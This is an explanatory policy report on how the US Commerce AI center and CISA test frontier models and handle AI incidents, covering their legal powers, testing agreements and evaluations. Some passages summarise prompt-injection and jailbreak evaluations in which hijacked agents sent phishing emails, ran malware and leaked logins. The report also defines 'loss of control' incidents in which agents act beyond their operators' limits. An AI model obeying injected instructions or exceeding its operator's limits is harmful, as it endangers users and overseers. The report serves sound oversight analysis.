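# The Roles of the US AI Safety Institute and CISA in Detecting and Responding to AI National Security Threats

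## What the two agencies are and what the law lets them do

People often name two civilian bodies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and a much smaller office in the Department of Commerce, when they ask who in the US government would notice an emergency caused by artificial intelligence (AI) and who would act on it. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends the computer networks of civilian federal agencies and helps the companies and local governments that run critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure covers 16 sectors, including energy, water and finance, whose failure would harm national security, the economy or public health.

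The Commerce office tests advanced AI models and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency. It was called the AI Safety Institute from 2023 and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025, and it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. In this report, "the Commerce AI center" refers to the office under all three names.

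Congress created CISA by statute in 2018 and has since added to its powers. The executive branch set up the Commerce Department's AI center by its own decision and has made every later change to the center's name and mission. Neither agency can force a private company to hand over a model for testing, or shut one down.

### Detection, escalation and response

Suppose that testers at the Commerce AI center find that an unreleased model can break into the control software that hundreds of water utilities run. With that finding, the government has detected a threat. In the next step, escalation, someone has to recognize that the result is more than a high benchmark score and bring it to people at CISA, the White House and the developer who can act on it. In the response, the software's maker writes a fix, CISA warns the utilities and helps the ones that ask, and the developer holds the model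 back until the fix is in place.

Each stage can fail even if the others work. Testers can't detect anything without access to the model. A finding can sit in a draft for weeks. An official who receives and understands a finding may still have no legal power to make anyone act on it.

The Center for a New American Security (2025), a Washington think tank, divided the problem similarly, into situational awareness, policy agility and incident response. It started from the premise that technical expertise in advanced AI remains concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government is trying to catch up. This matters a lot for detection because the people best placed to notice a dangerous capability usually work for the company that built the model.

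"Response" has a narrower meaning in some federal documents. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed in June 2026, "AI incident response" means preparing for, finding and recovering from "performance degradation or data loss or spillage of AI systems". The definition covers problems with the AI system itself, whether they come from malfunctions or attacks by adversaries. A model that works properly while helping somebody plan an attack seems to fall outside it. NIST is considering a similar split in its revised guidance, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, with one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. People at the workshop behind that plan also warned that automated attacks and failures of AI agents may move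 faster than human responders can, which would affect escalation most.

### The threats in question

Four kinds of danger recur in federal work on AI and national security, and the two agencies' roles look quite different from one danger to the next.

In an AI-aided cyberattack, an attacker uses a model to find flaws in software, write code that exploits them, or run whole stages of an intrusion. The Commerce AI center measures how well models do this work. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment page from December 2025, lists vulnerability research, exploit development and the automation of cyber workflows among the skills the center evaluates. CISA deals with the victims, and it makes little difference to that work whether a person or a model wrote the malicious code.

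**Help with biological or chemical weapons.** A model might supply expertise that a would-be attacker lacks, for instance by designing a molecule or explaining why an experiment failed. The center also evaluates models for this risk. CISA's listed duties do not call for comparable expertise, and its role would be limited to the hospitals or chemical plants that an attack might strain.

**Theft of model weights.** Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In NSPM-11, Trump assigned the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, to help companies protect their most advanced AI technology. This help may include threat intelligence, personnel vetting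 and better data center security. Neither Commerce nor Homeland Security was assigned this task, although CISA could still assist a company after a break-in.

**Loss of control** occurs when an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks with tools and little supervision) takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach its operator's limits. The center, NSA and CISA agreed on a definition of such a "control incident" only in October 2026, in voluntary guidance for developers. The definition excludes cases in which an outside attacker gave the agent its instructions, which are closer to ordinary hacking.

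### How the Commerce AI center came about

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI safety, signed on October 30, 2023, gave NIST the job of writing guidelines for testing AI models. The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute to do this work. The department announced it at the UK's AI Safety Summit that November, and the institute's first budget, in March 2024, was $10 million, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*.

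The only compulsory tool in the 2023 order was a reporting requirement. Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute on industrial mobilization, to make developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety test results to the government. They reported to the Commerce Department as a whole, and the institute had no power to enforce the requirement itself. Trump rescinded the order in his first week back in office, as GovTech's *Trump Executive Order Aims to Position U.S. as AI Leader* noted, and this removed the basis for the requirement. The institute survived because the department had set it up as one of its own units and could keep it without the order.

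In October 2024, Biden defined the institute's role more clearly in a second presidential document, the national security memorandum known as NSM-25. He made the institute the government's main point of contact for AI developers willing to have their models tested, before or after release. He also told it to report findings of serious danger to the developer, with advice on reducing the risk. This is one of the few escalation duties for AI that any federal document has spelled out. A month later the institute formed the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of agencies that share expertise and run joint tests. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* presents this as a way of carrying out the memorandum. The institute chaired the taskforce, and CISA was a founding member, along with NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its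 laboratories. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies. It remains the clearest standing link between the center and CISA.

In section 3(f) of NSPM-11, Trump rescinded and replaced NSM-25 and its associated guidance. He addressed the new memorandum to fifteen officials, including the Secretary of Homeland Security and the heads of the FBI and the CIA, but not the Secretary of Commerce. The memorandum gives the center no task. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from an organization that places technical experts in government, reports that some observers were surprised by how little the June 2026 documents gave Commerce to do, given the testing the center already did.

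The center's current mandate comes mostly from its parent department, Commerce. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the center and gave it a new mission. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits. The new mission kept more of the center's old work than that language suggests. The center would be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI systems. It would sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also study foreign AI systems for hidden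 backdoors and represent US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

So the contact role that Biden assigned by presidential memorandum now rests on a designation by the Commerce Secretary. The change may make little difference to a developer that wants its model tested, but it matters more for other departments, because the Secretary cannot tell NSA or CISA to route their dealings with AI companies through his office.

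### The AI Action Plan and the change of name

The center's other current source of work is America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published on July 23, 2025. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in the plan, and NIST counts seventeen taskings for the center. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archive copy of the text, the center is to evaluate frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest level of general capability, for national security risks. It is to evaluate Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points, work with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA on methods for controlling AI systems, and host meetings at least twice a year at which agencies compare their ways of testing. The plan also gives it a part in gathering and sharing intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects.

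According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan calls for the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, to create an information sharing and analysis center for AI threats and to advise companies on fixing vulnerabilities in AI systems. It also calls for revising CISA's playbooks for handling incidents.

The plan carries little legal authority. Its contents appear under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions". An agency needs authority under an existing law to carry out any of these actions, and companies can decline to cooperate without breaking any rule. The plan has still been quite effective at directing work inside the government. When NIST announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said the center had renegotiated its older agreements to reflect the plan and the Secretary's instructions. In November 2026, sixteen months after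 the plan was published, NIST was still citing it as the reason for its work on incident response.

In the most recent change, Trump signed an order on September 29, 2026, that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in official communications (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence*, gives its number as 14434. The full text, printed in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, doesn't mention the center. It uses the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence for the new term, and a standard clause leaves every agency's legal authority unchanged.

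The center had taken its present name by mid-October. Its mission, as stated on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, matches Lutnick's June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Readers of federal documents from late 2026 can therefore take "SI" to mean ordinary AI and expect to see both terms, since Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some agencies still writing "AI" in December.

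### An office without a founding statute

No act of Congress appears to establish the Commerce AI center. NIST cites none in describing the center's mission, and the executive branch took all the steps that created it. Congress does fund the center. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* reports that the fiscal year 2026 spending bill includes $10 million for its operations, within a larger sum of $55 million. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) also gives a figure of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of the center's British counterpart. But an appropriation only lets an office spend money and gives it no power over anyone outside the government.

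The center has no legal authority of its own and relies on that of its parent, NIST. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to work on standards and guidelines for AI, and allowed it to support measurement research and enter into cooperative research agreements. This authority lets the center test a model with the developer's consent, but the act includes no power to inspect a model without consent or penalize a developer for refusing.

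The executive branch can therefore rearrange the center more or less at will. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by the news site The Information about a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the center. In November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that the center's leaders had been told to report informally to a White House office. The center had no permanent director at that point. The government had hired and fired one within days in April, and his successor had resigned after a few months.

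Critics of this arrangement in the AP's account fear that officials might soften findings to suit the tech industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. Members of Congress who dislike the arrangement can't hold the administration to a founding act, because the center doesn't have one.

Another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, has stronger powers than the center. It administers export controls, which Horizon reports the department used in June 2026 to restrict foreign access to a particular frontier model. The center may supply technical evidence for such a decision, but it cannot make it.

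### What Congress gave CISA

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2018 turned an existing directorate of the Department of Homeland Security into CISA, an agency with its own director and a list of duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Cybersecurity and & Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)* lists those duties by section. Section 2202(c) of the Homeland Security Act, added by the 2018 act, puts CISA's director in charge of the agency's cybersecurity and critical infrastructure programs, including "national cybersecurity asset response activities". Asset response means helping the victim of an attack find where the intruder got in, close the gap and get systems running again, while the FBI leads the criminal investigation.

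The listed duties do not mention AI. CISA's jurisdiction depends on what is under threat, so it covers an intrusion into a water utility whether the intruder is a foreign intelligence officer, a teenager or an AI agent acting outside its limits. But CISA has little basis for using its powers when a model has shown an alarming skill in a company's laboratory and has not yet harmed a network or a pipeline. The agency's first AI roadmap, from November 2023, likewise did not include measuring what frontier models can do. Its five lines of effort were CISA's own use of AI, the security of AI software, the protection of infrastructure from malicious use of AI, cooperation with partners, and staff training.

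Section 2202(c)(4) makes CISA responsible for coordinating "a national effort to secure and protect against critical infrastructure risks". An April 2024 presidential memorandum gave CISA the title of National Coordinator for this role, but the duty comes from the statute. In practice, coordinating means convening and advising. Each of the 16 sectors also has its own lead department, such as Treasury for finance and Energy for the power grid. Some sectors have regulators that can issue binding rules, which CISA generally cannot do. If a bank or utility ignores CISA's advice, the agency has to rely on the sector's regulator to act.

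**Directives.** CISA has real authority over civilian federal agencies under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. Under section 2202(c)(3), CISA carries out the Secretary of Homeland Security's responsibilities under that law. The 2014 act defines a binding operational directive as "a compulsory direction to an agency". "Agency" there means a part of the federal government, so these directives don't bind private companies, states or cities. They usually set lasting requirements. In November 2021, for example, CISA ordered agencies to fix every vulnerability in its public catalog of those that attackers were known to be exploiting, with a deadline for each.

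Emergency directives are for more urgent threats. When a known or reasonably suspected threat substantially endangers an agency's information security, the Secretary may order the agency's head to take "any lawful action with respect to the operation of the information system". In December 2020, after Russian spies hid malicious code in updates to the SolarWinds Orion network software, CISA used this power to make agencies disconnect or power down affected copies.

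The power extends to systems that another organization runs on an agency's behalf. If a civilian department used a commercial model on a contractor's servers and the model began to behave dangerously, CISA could order the department to cut it off. The order would bind only the department, so the developer could keep serving the same model to everyone else. CISA could not give such an order to the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, because the 2014 act gives the matching authority over their systems to the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence. In the June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump told CISA to use its directives to speed up the defense of civilian agencies, but an executive order cannot extend those directives to bodies that the statute does not bind.

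**Technical help.** Section 2202(c)(5) of the Homeland Security Act lets CISA give analysis, expertise and hands-on assistance to the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. Section 2209 covers incident response for federal and private bodies more widely. Under both provisions, CISA provides help "upon request", so a company whose model weights have been stolen by an intruder can call CISA in or keep it out and hire a private firm. Many victims have reasons to prefer a private firm, including their lawyers' advice.

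**Subpoenas.** Since 2021 CISA has had a limited power to compel information, also in section 2209. The agency scans the internet for exposed equipment and often finds a vulnerable device, such as an industrial controller, without being able to tell who owns it. If the flaw seems to affect critical infrastructure, CISA may subpoena the internet provider for the customer's identity and contact details so that it can warn the owner. It must notify the owner within seven days of receiving the name, and the power does not cover home computers or personal phones. The power is of almost no use for learning about frontier AI, because the owners of the leading models are already known and the subpoena cannot be used to obtain the test results, incident logs and internal warnings that the government may lack.

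The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires covered companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA. It also gives CISA a second subpoena power, which the agency can use when a company fails to report and then ignores a request for information.

An agency also needs staff to use its legal powers. Horizon found in June 2026 that CISA had lost about a third of its staff over the previous year and was on its third acting director, and that the Senate had confirmed none of its recent leaders.

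### The powers compared

The table lists six powers that an AI emergency might require, as the law stood in December 2026. The division of incident reports in the third row follows the October 2026 guidance, as summarized in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. On public warnings, the center can publish but has at times chosen not to. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why its reports on the safety of AI systems had stopped appearing.

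| Power | Commerce AI center | CISA |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model | **Yes, with consent.** Covers developers that agree, and any model whose weights are open to download. Basis: the Secretary's June 2025 mission statement; NIST's research authority under the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. | **No power over private models.** May assess the security of infrastructure systems when the owner asks. Basis: Homeland Security Act, sections 2202(c)(5) and 2209. |
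| Demand information | **No.** Companies share what they choose to share. | **Narrow.** May subpoena the identity of the owner of a vulnerable device linked to critical infrastructure (Homeland Security Act, section 2209), and information from covered companies that fail to report a cyber incident (2022 reporting act). |
| Receive reports | **Yes, voluntary only.** Developers may report control incidents and near-misses to the center and NSA. Basis: the October 2026 joint guidance. | **Yes, some compulsory.** Civilian agencies must report security incidents (2014 act), and so must covered infrastructure companies (2022 reporting act). Anyone else may report voluntarily. |
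| Warn the public | **Yes, with no duty to do so.** May publish evaluations. Basis: NIST's general research role; for Chinese models, the AI Action Plan. | **Yes.** May issue alerts and advisories on cyber threats to government, industry and the public. Basis: Homeland Security Act, section 2209. |
| Give an order | **No.** | **Yes, to civilian federal agencies only.** Basis: binding operational and emergency directives under the 2014 act (44 U.S.C. 3553). |
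| Halt a system | **No.** | **Only in civilian federal use.** May order an agency to disconnect a system that it runs or that a contractor runs for it (44 U.S.C. 3553(h)). No power over a developer's own servers, training runs or other customers. |

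## Testing models before release: the Commerce AI center's agreements with developers

The leading American developers keep the weights of their best models private, so the Commerce AI center can examine those models only under voluntary agreements with each company. These agreements are a civilian agency's main chance to learn of a dangerous capability before the public or an attacker can use the model.

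### From access to a finding

A test begins when the developer gives the center access to a model, either before release (a pre-deployment evaluation) or afterwards. Developers frequently supply a version with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the May 2026 announcement of the center's newest agreements. The released version will usually refuse to write an attack on a web browser, so testing it would mostly measure how often it refuses. Attackers sometimes get around refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat the safeguards, and a thief who copied the weights could remove the safeguards entirely. Testing without safeguards shows what the model could do for these people.

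The testers then give the model tasks like those a real attacker would face. For cyber risks, they may point the model at known flaws in software and see whether it can write working exploits, or put it in a simulated company network and count how many steps of an attack it completes. Biological and chemical risks are harder to test this directly, because nobody wants the model to complete the task. One common method is the uplift study, in which some volunteers attempt a safer, related task with the model's help, others attempt it without, and the researchers compare the two groups. In November, the center used NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) to ask for public comment on a draft guide to evaluating uplift.

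Some of this testing must be secret because a good test question about nuclear weapons may itself reveal sensitive information. The agreements support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a separate classified process for benchmarking cyber capabilities, with the NSA's director in a leading role.

Finally, the center shares its results with the developer and with other parts of the government. The developer can strengthen the safeguards, retrain the model or postpone the release. NIST's announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides whether to change anything. Other agencies can prepare, for instance by looking for the same software flaws in their own systems.

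### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

The center signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on August 29, 2024, according to the EA Crux Project. That November, the center and its British counterpart published their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Testing continued after the change of president. On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of participating developers to at least five. The center had renegotiated its older agreements, but NIST did not say which terms changed. Cybersecurity Dive called the May agreements a significant reversal for an administration that had scrapped earlier AI security reviews as too burdensome. It attributed the reversal to Anthropic's announcement that its Claude Mythos model was too dangerous to release publicly.

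Industry welcomed the arrangement. In Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called the center "the right institutional home within government" for evaluation work. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that technology companies could not carry out national security evaluations on their own. That seems right for weapons, where much of the relevant knowledge is classified. But Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, wrote that the center would need to publish what it was testing for as well as the names of the companies it was testing with. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a model that passed had faced a demanding test.

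NIST soon took the announcement off its website. White House officials had told the center to remove it while they finished an executive order on AI security, according to a Wall Street Journal article that also ran in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Testing appears to have continued. In July, two people familiar with the center's work told Transformer that the center was still testing frontier models as it always had, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

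### The TRAINS Taskforce and CISA's place in it

When the center lacks the knowledge a test requires, it can turn to the other agencies in the TRAINS Taskforce. CISA is itself a member, as is its parent, the Department of Homeland Security. NIST lists NSA, the Energy Department's laboratories, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and the National Institutes of Health among the founding members.

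The taskforce covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological dangers, as well as cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Its members also conduct joint red-teaming exercises, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses.

The taskforce is CISA's best chance of hearing about a dangerous model early. Suppose again that an unreleased model can break into the control software of water utilities. A CISA specialist could help design the test and watch the model succeed. The specialist might also know which utilities run the software and whom to call there, which the center's staff probably would not.

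Membership in the taskforce doesn't guarantee any of this, though. NIST says that evaluators from across the government "may participate" in evaluations and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. Its public descriptions do not specify which findings must go to CISA, who must send them, or how quickly. Even the center's duty to warn developers of serious dangers ended when Biden's memorandum did. A CISA employee who learns of a finding through the taskforce may also need the developer's permission to warn a utility about it, or the recipient may need a security clearance.

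### What a published evaluation looks like

The center's published evaluations from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern Chinese models, as the AI Action Plan directs. The center does not need an agreement with the developer to test a model whose weights are open. The published evaluations are the best public evidence of how well the center can test models.

The center released its first such evaluation on September 30, 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the center compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately with universities and other agencies. On software engineering and cyber tasks, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

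To measure security, the testers hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents would read while doing a job for a user. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. When the testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

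Lutnick used the release to announce that "American AI dominates", and because the center answers to him, it could be suspected of choosing tests that favor American models. For its next DeepSeek evaluation, the center guarded against this by committing to its benchmarks in advance. NIST's May report, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), covers nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the benchmarks were not public, so developers are unlikely to have trained models on the answers.

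To combine the scores, the center borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model has a capability θ, every task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If capability and difficulty are equal, the model has a 50% chance. The center fitted these values to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving the five domains equal weight, and converted the capabilities to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. By that scale, GPT-5.5 had more than ten times DeepSeek's odds on a given task.

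The average hides large differences between subjects. DeepSeek's model solved 96% or 97% of the problems on all three mathematics tests, close to the American leaders. On a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges, it reached an estimated 32%, against 71% for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's own benchmark results put the model level with American systems about two months old, while the center's put it about eight months behind. This correction helps people planning defenses estimate how long they have before a skill seen in the best American models appears in a model anyone can download.

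The evaluation of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came closer to an early warning. Moonshot released the model on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights by July 27. The center and the UK's AI Security Institute published their results on July 23 in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, they gave the model 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target. The most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

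The other test used a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, but it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had given it a way in. They noted that the simulated network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path deliberately included for the attacker to find. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

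The two institutes had a usable finding within a week of the model's release and a few days before its weights were due to be published, but they had no power to delay publication. Once a model's weights are published, users who run it on their own machines can get around its safeguards, as NIST noted that month about another Chinese model.

These evaluations reveal much less about the center's work on biological and chemical weapons. The science tests in the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation measure reasoning at olympiad and doctoral level, but they don't directly measure how much the model could help with a weapon. Capability tests also miss some kinds of bad behavior by AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. An agent can make a serious mistake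 while booking the right flight, and testers will miss it unless they check every step.

### More than 40 evaluations

In May 2026 NIST said that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. The number is good evidence that developers were cooperating and that the center could handle a regular flow of work. The evaluations of unreleased models matter most, because they let the center see capabilities that the public had not seen.

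The total counts evaluations, however, and the center may have tested one model several times. NIST said the agreements cover tests both before and after release, but it did not say how many of the evaluations were of each kind. It also did not give the number of models or developers, the length of the tests, or the share that covered biological risks. Nor did it report how many evaluations found something dangerous, or whether any developer changed or delayed a model as a result.

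Indirect evidence on that last point reflects poorly on the center. Transformer looked at the safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models. Both companies listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none that the Commerce AI center had found. The center may have privately reported problems, perhaps classified ones, that the companies could not publish. But the British institute also does sensitive work, and its findings still appear in the documents.

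### What follows a bad result

Even when a developer cooperates and the testing is thorough, no public rule specifies what the government does next. There is no published score above which a model counts as too dangerous to release, and no official is responsible for making that decision.

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The department used its export control powers and cited an undisclosed national security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for all users. The department allowed a set of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls entirely on June 30.

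The center seems to have tested the technology days before the shutdown, and its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the technology could do. Transformer concluded that these evaluations had little influence on the outcome and that the outcome resulted from a contest among the president's advisers and several business leaders. It wrote that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to the center.

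Five Democratic senators raised the problem in a letter dated August 3 (U.S. Senate, 2026). They said the concern behind the June order later turned out to be "a narrow jailbreak finding", and they asked how the administration tells an isolated jailbreak or a fixable flaw from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. The distinction matters to a testing body because testers can find a jailbreak in almost any model given enough time, so a government that shuts down a model over one jailbreak would have grounds to shut down nearly all of them. The senators also asked which agencies make these decisions, naming both the center and CISA, and what chance a company has to present technical evidence or appeal. They wanted Congress to write the answers into law.

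Fear of an unpredictable response could also make the testing worse, because a developer that expects its product to be pulled from the market overnight after a bad result has a reason to show the center less. AI analysts in the Journal's report raised a similar concern, that the new federal process could change how companies plan their releases if they expect security officials to delay them.

The government also has leverage as a buyer. NIST lists an agreement under which the center helps evaluate AI models that the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, is considering for a federal service called USAi. A company whose model does poorly could lose a sale, but the result would not stop anyone else from using the model.

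### Money and directors

The center had its regular budget of $10 million a year plus a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. Transformer therefore put its funds for 2026 at about $15 million. The British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The center has a strong reputation for talent, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, earlier led work at OpenAI on aligning models with human intentions. But a small team that has to test several new frontier models in the same month must choose which ones to examine closely.

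The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director in April. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Fall replaced him the same month and resigned on July 20. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason, although an official cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said Fall's appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, also became the center's acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still empty in November.

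Technical staff carry out the testing, so it's hard to say how much the turnover harmed it. The turnover more clearly harmed the center's ability to escalate a warning. If the center finds something alarming, its director has to persuade cabinet officials and a company's chief executive to take it seriously, possibly within a day or two. An acting director who also has to run all of NIST is poorly placed to do that.

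### The halt in publication

In June 2026, a week after Trump signed the executive order on AI security, the Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models. They included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The newspaper's anonymous sources said the halt would last while the administration put the order into effect. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over model evaluation.

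The White House gave no reason on the record. In its comment to the Journal, it called Trump's AI agenda a "whole-of-government effort" and praised Cairncross, but did not address the instruction. In November it did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. Representative Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, had asked Lutnick in August to justify the halt, the removal of the May announcement and the departures of both directors.

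The halt was partial. On July 17 the center released a 21-page report on another Chinese model, NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and the Kimi K3 results followed six days later. Perhaps the instruction covered only American models, or officials made exceptions. NIST's news page showed no further model evaluations as of December 5. The center has continued to issue guidance, including the November draft on uplift and the October practices on AI incidents, which it wrote with NSA and CISA. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes those practices.

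Khanna also made a narrower complaint, that the center had stopped publishing the tests for Communist Party talking points that the AI Action Plan calls for. In its first DeepSeek evaluation, the center reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as the American models. The May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered five domains but included no such test, so the change seems to have begun before the June halt.

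Some Republicans also want the center to resume publishing its reports. Senator Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and another White House official in late June, asking them to let the center publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, and he wanted the center to work alongside NSA. There is a reasonable case for secrecy when the center tests an unreleased American model, since foreign spies could use a detailed account of the model's hacking skills to choose which company's weights to steal. The case is much weaker for a model that anyone can download, because attackers can already test it themselves, while a water utility or a small software firm probably lacks the staff to do so.

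## Collecting reports of AI incidents: CISA's exercises, playbook and reporting rule

When criminals misuse an AI model months after its release, or an intruder copies files from a developer's servers, the government finds out through reports, usually from the victim, the AI company or a security firm. Tests done before release cannot reveal such events. CISA is the main civilian agency that collects incident reports. In December 2026 it still relied mostly on companies to report voluntarily, because the rule that will require many of them to report had not taken effect.

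### The 2024 exercises

CISA began preparing for AI incidents with a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through what they would do at each stage of a crisis without touching live systems. On June 13, 2024, more than 50 AI specialists from US agencies, foreign governments and private companies spent four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, working through an imaginary attack. CISA described it as the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership CISA set up so that it and companies could plan for attacks together, hosted the exercise.

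Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir sent officials to the exercise, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). The scenario was a cyberattack on a system that used AI. CISA kept the details private at the time, as agencies usually do, and later posted the scenario on its website. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the exercise's goals, which included examining how companies respond to an AI incident that unfolds in several stages, and what information government and industry would need from each other.

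Clayton Romans, the JCDC's associate director, told Axios that the exercise helped CISA work out whom to contact at a company during an AI incident, and helped companies work out whom to contact in the government. Without those contacts, escalation can fail in the first hour. An engineer who notices at night that someone is pulling unusual amounts of data off a model server needs a name and phone number at CISA. CISA's analysts need to reach someone who understands the model, and a company's press office may not know who that is.

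CISA ran a second exercise with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were building AI into their own operations, and used the exercise to test a draft playbook for sharing information.

### The January 2025 playbook

CISA published the finished document, the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, on January 14, 2025, six days before President Biden left office. It is a guide to voluntary information sharing and creates no reporting requirements.

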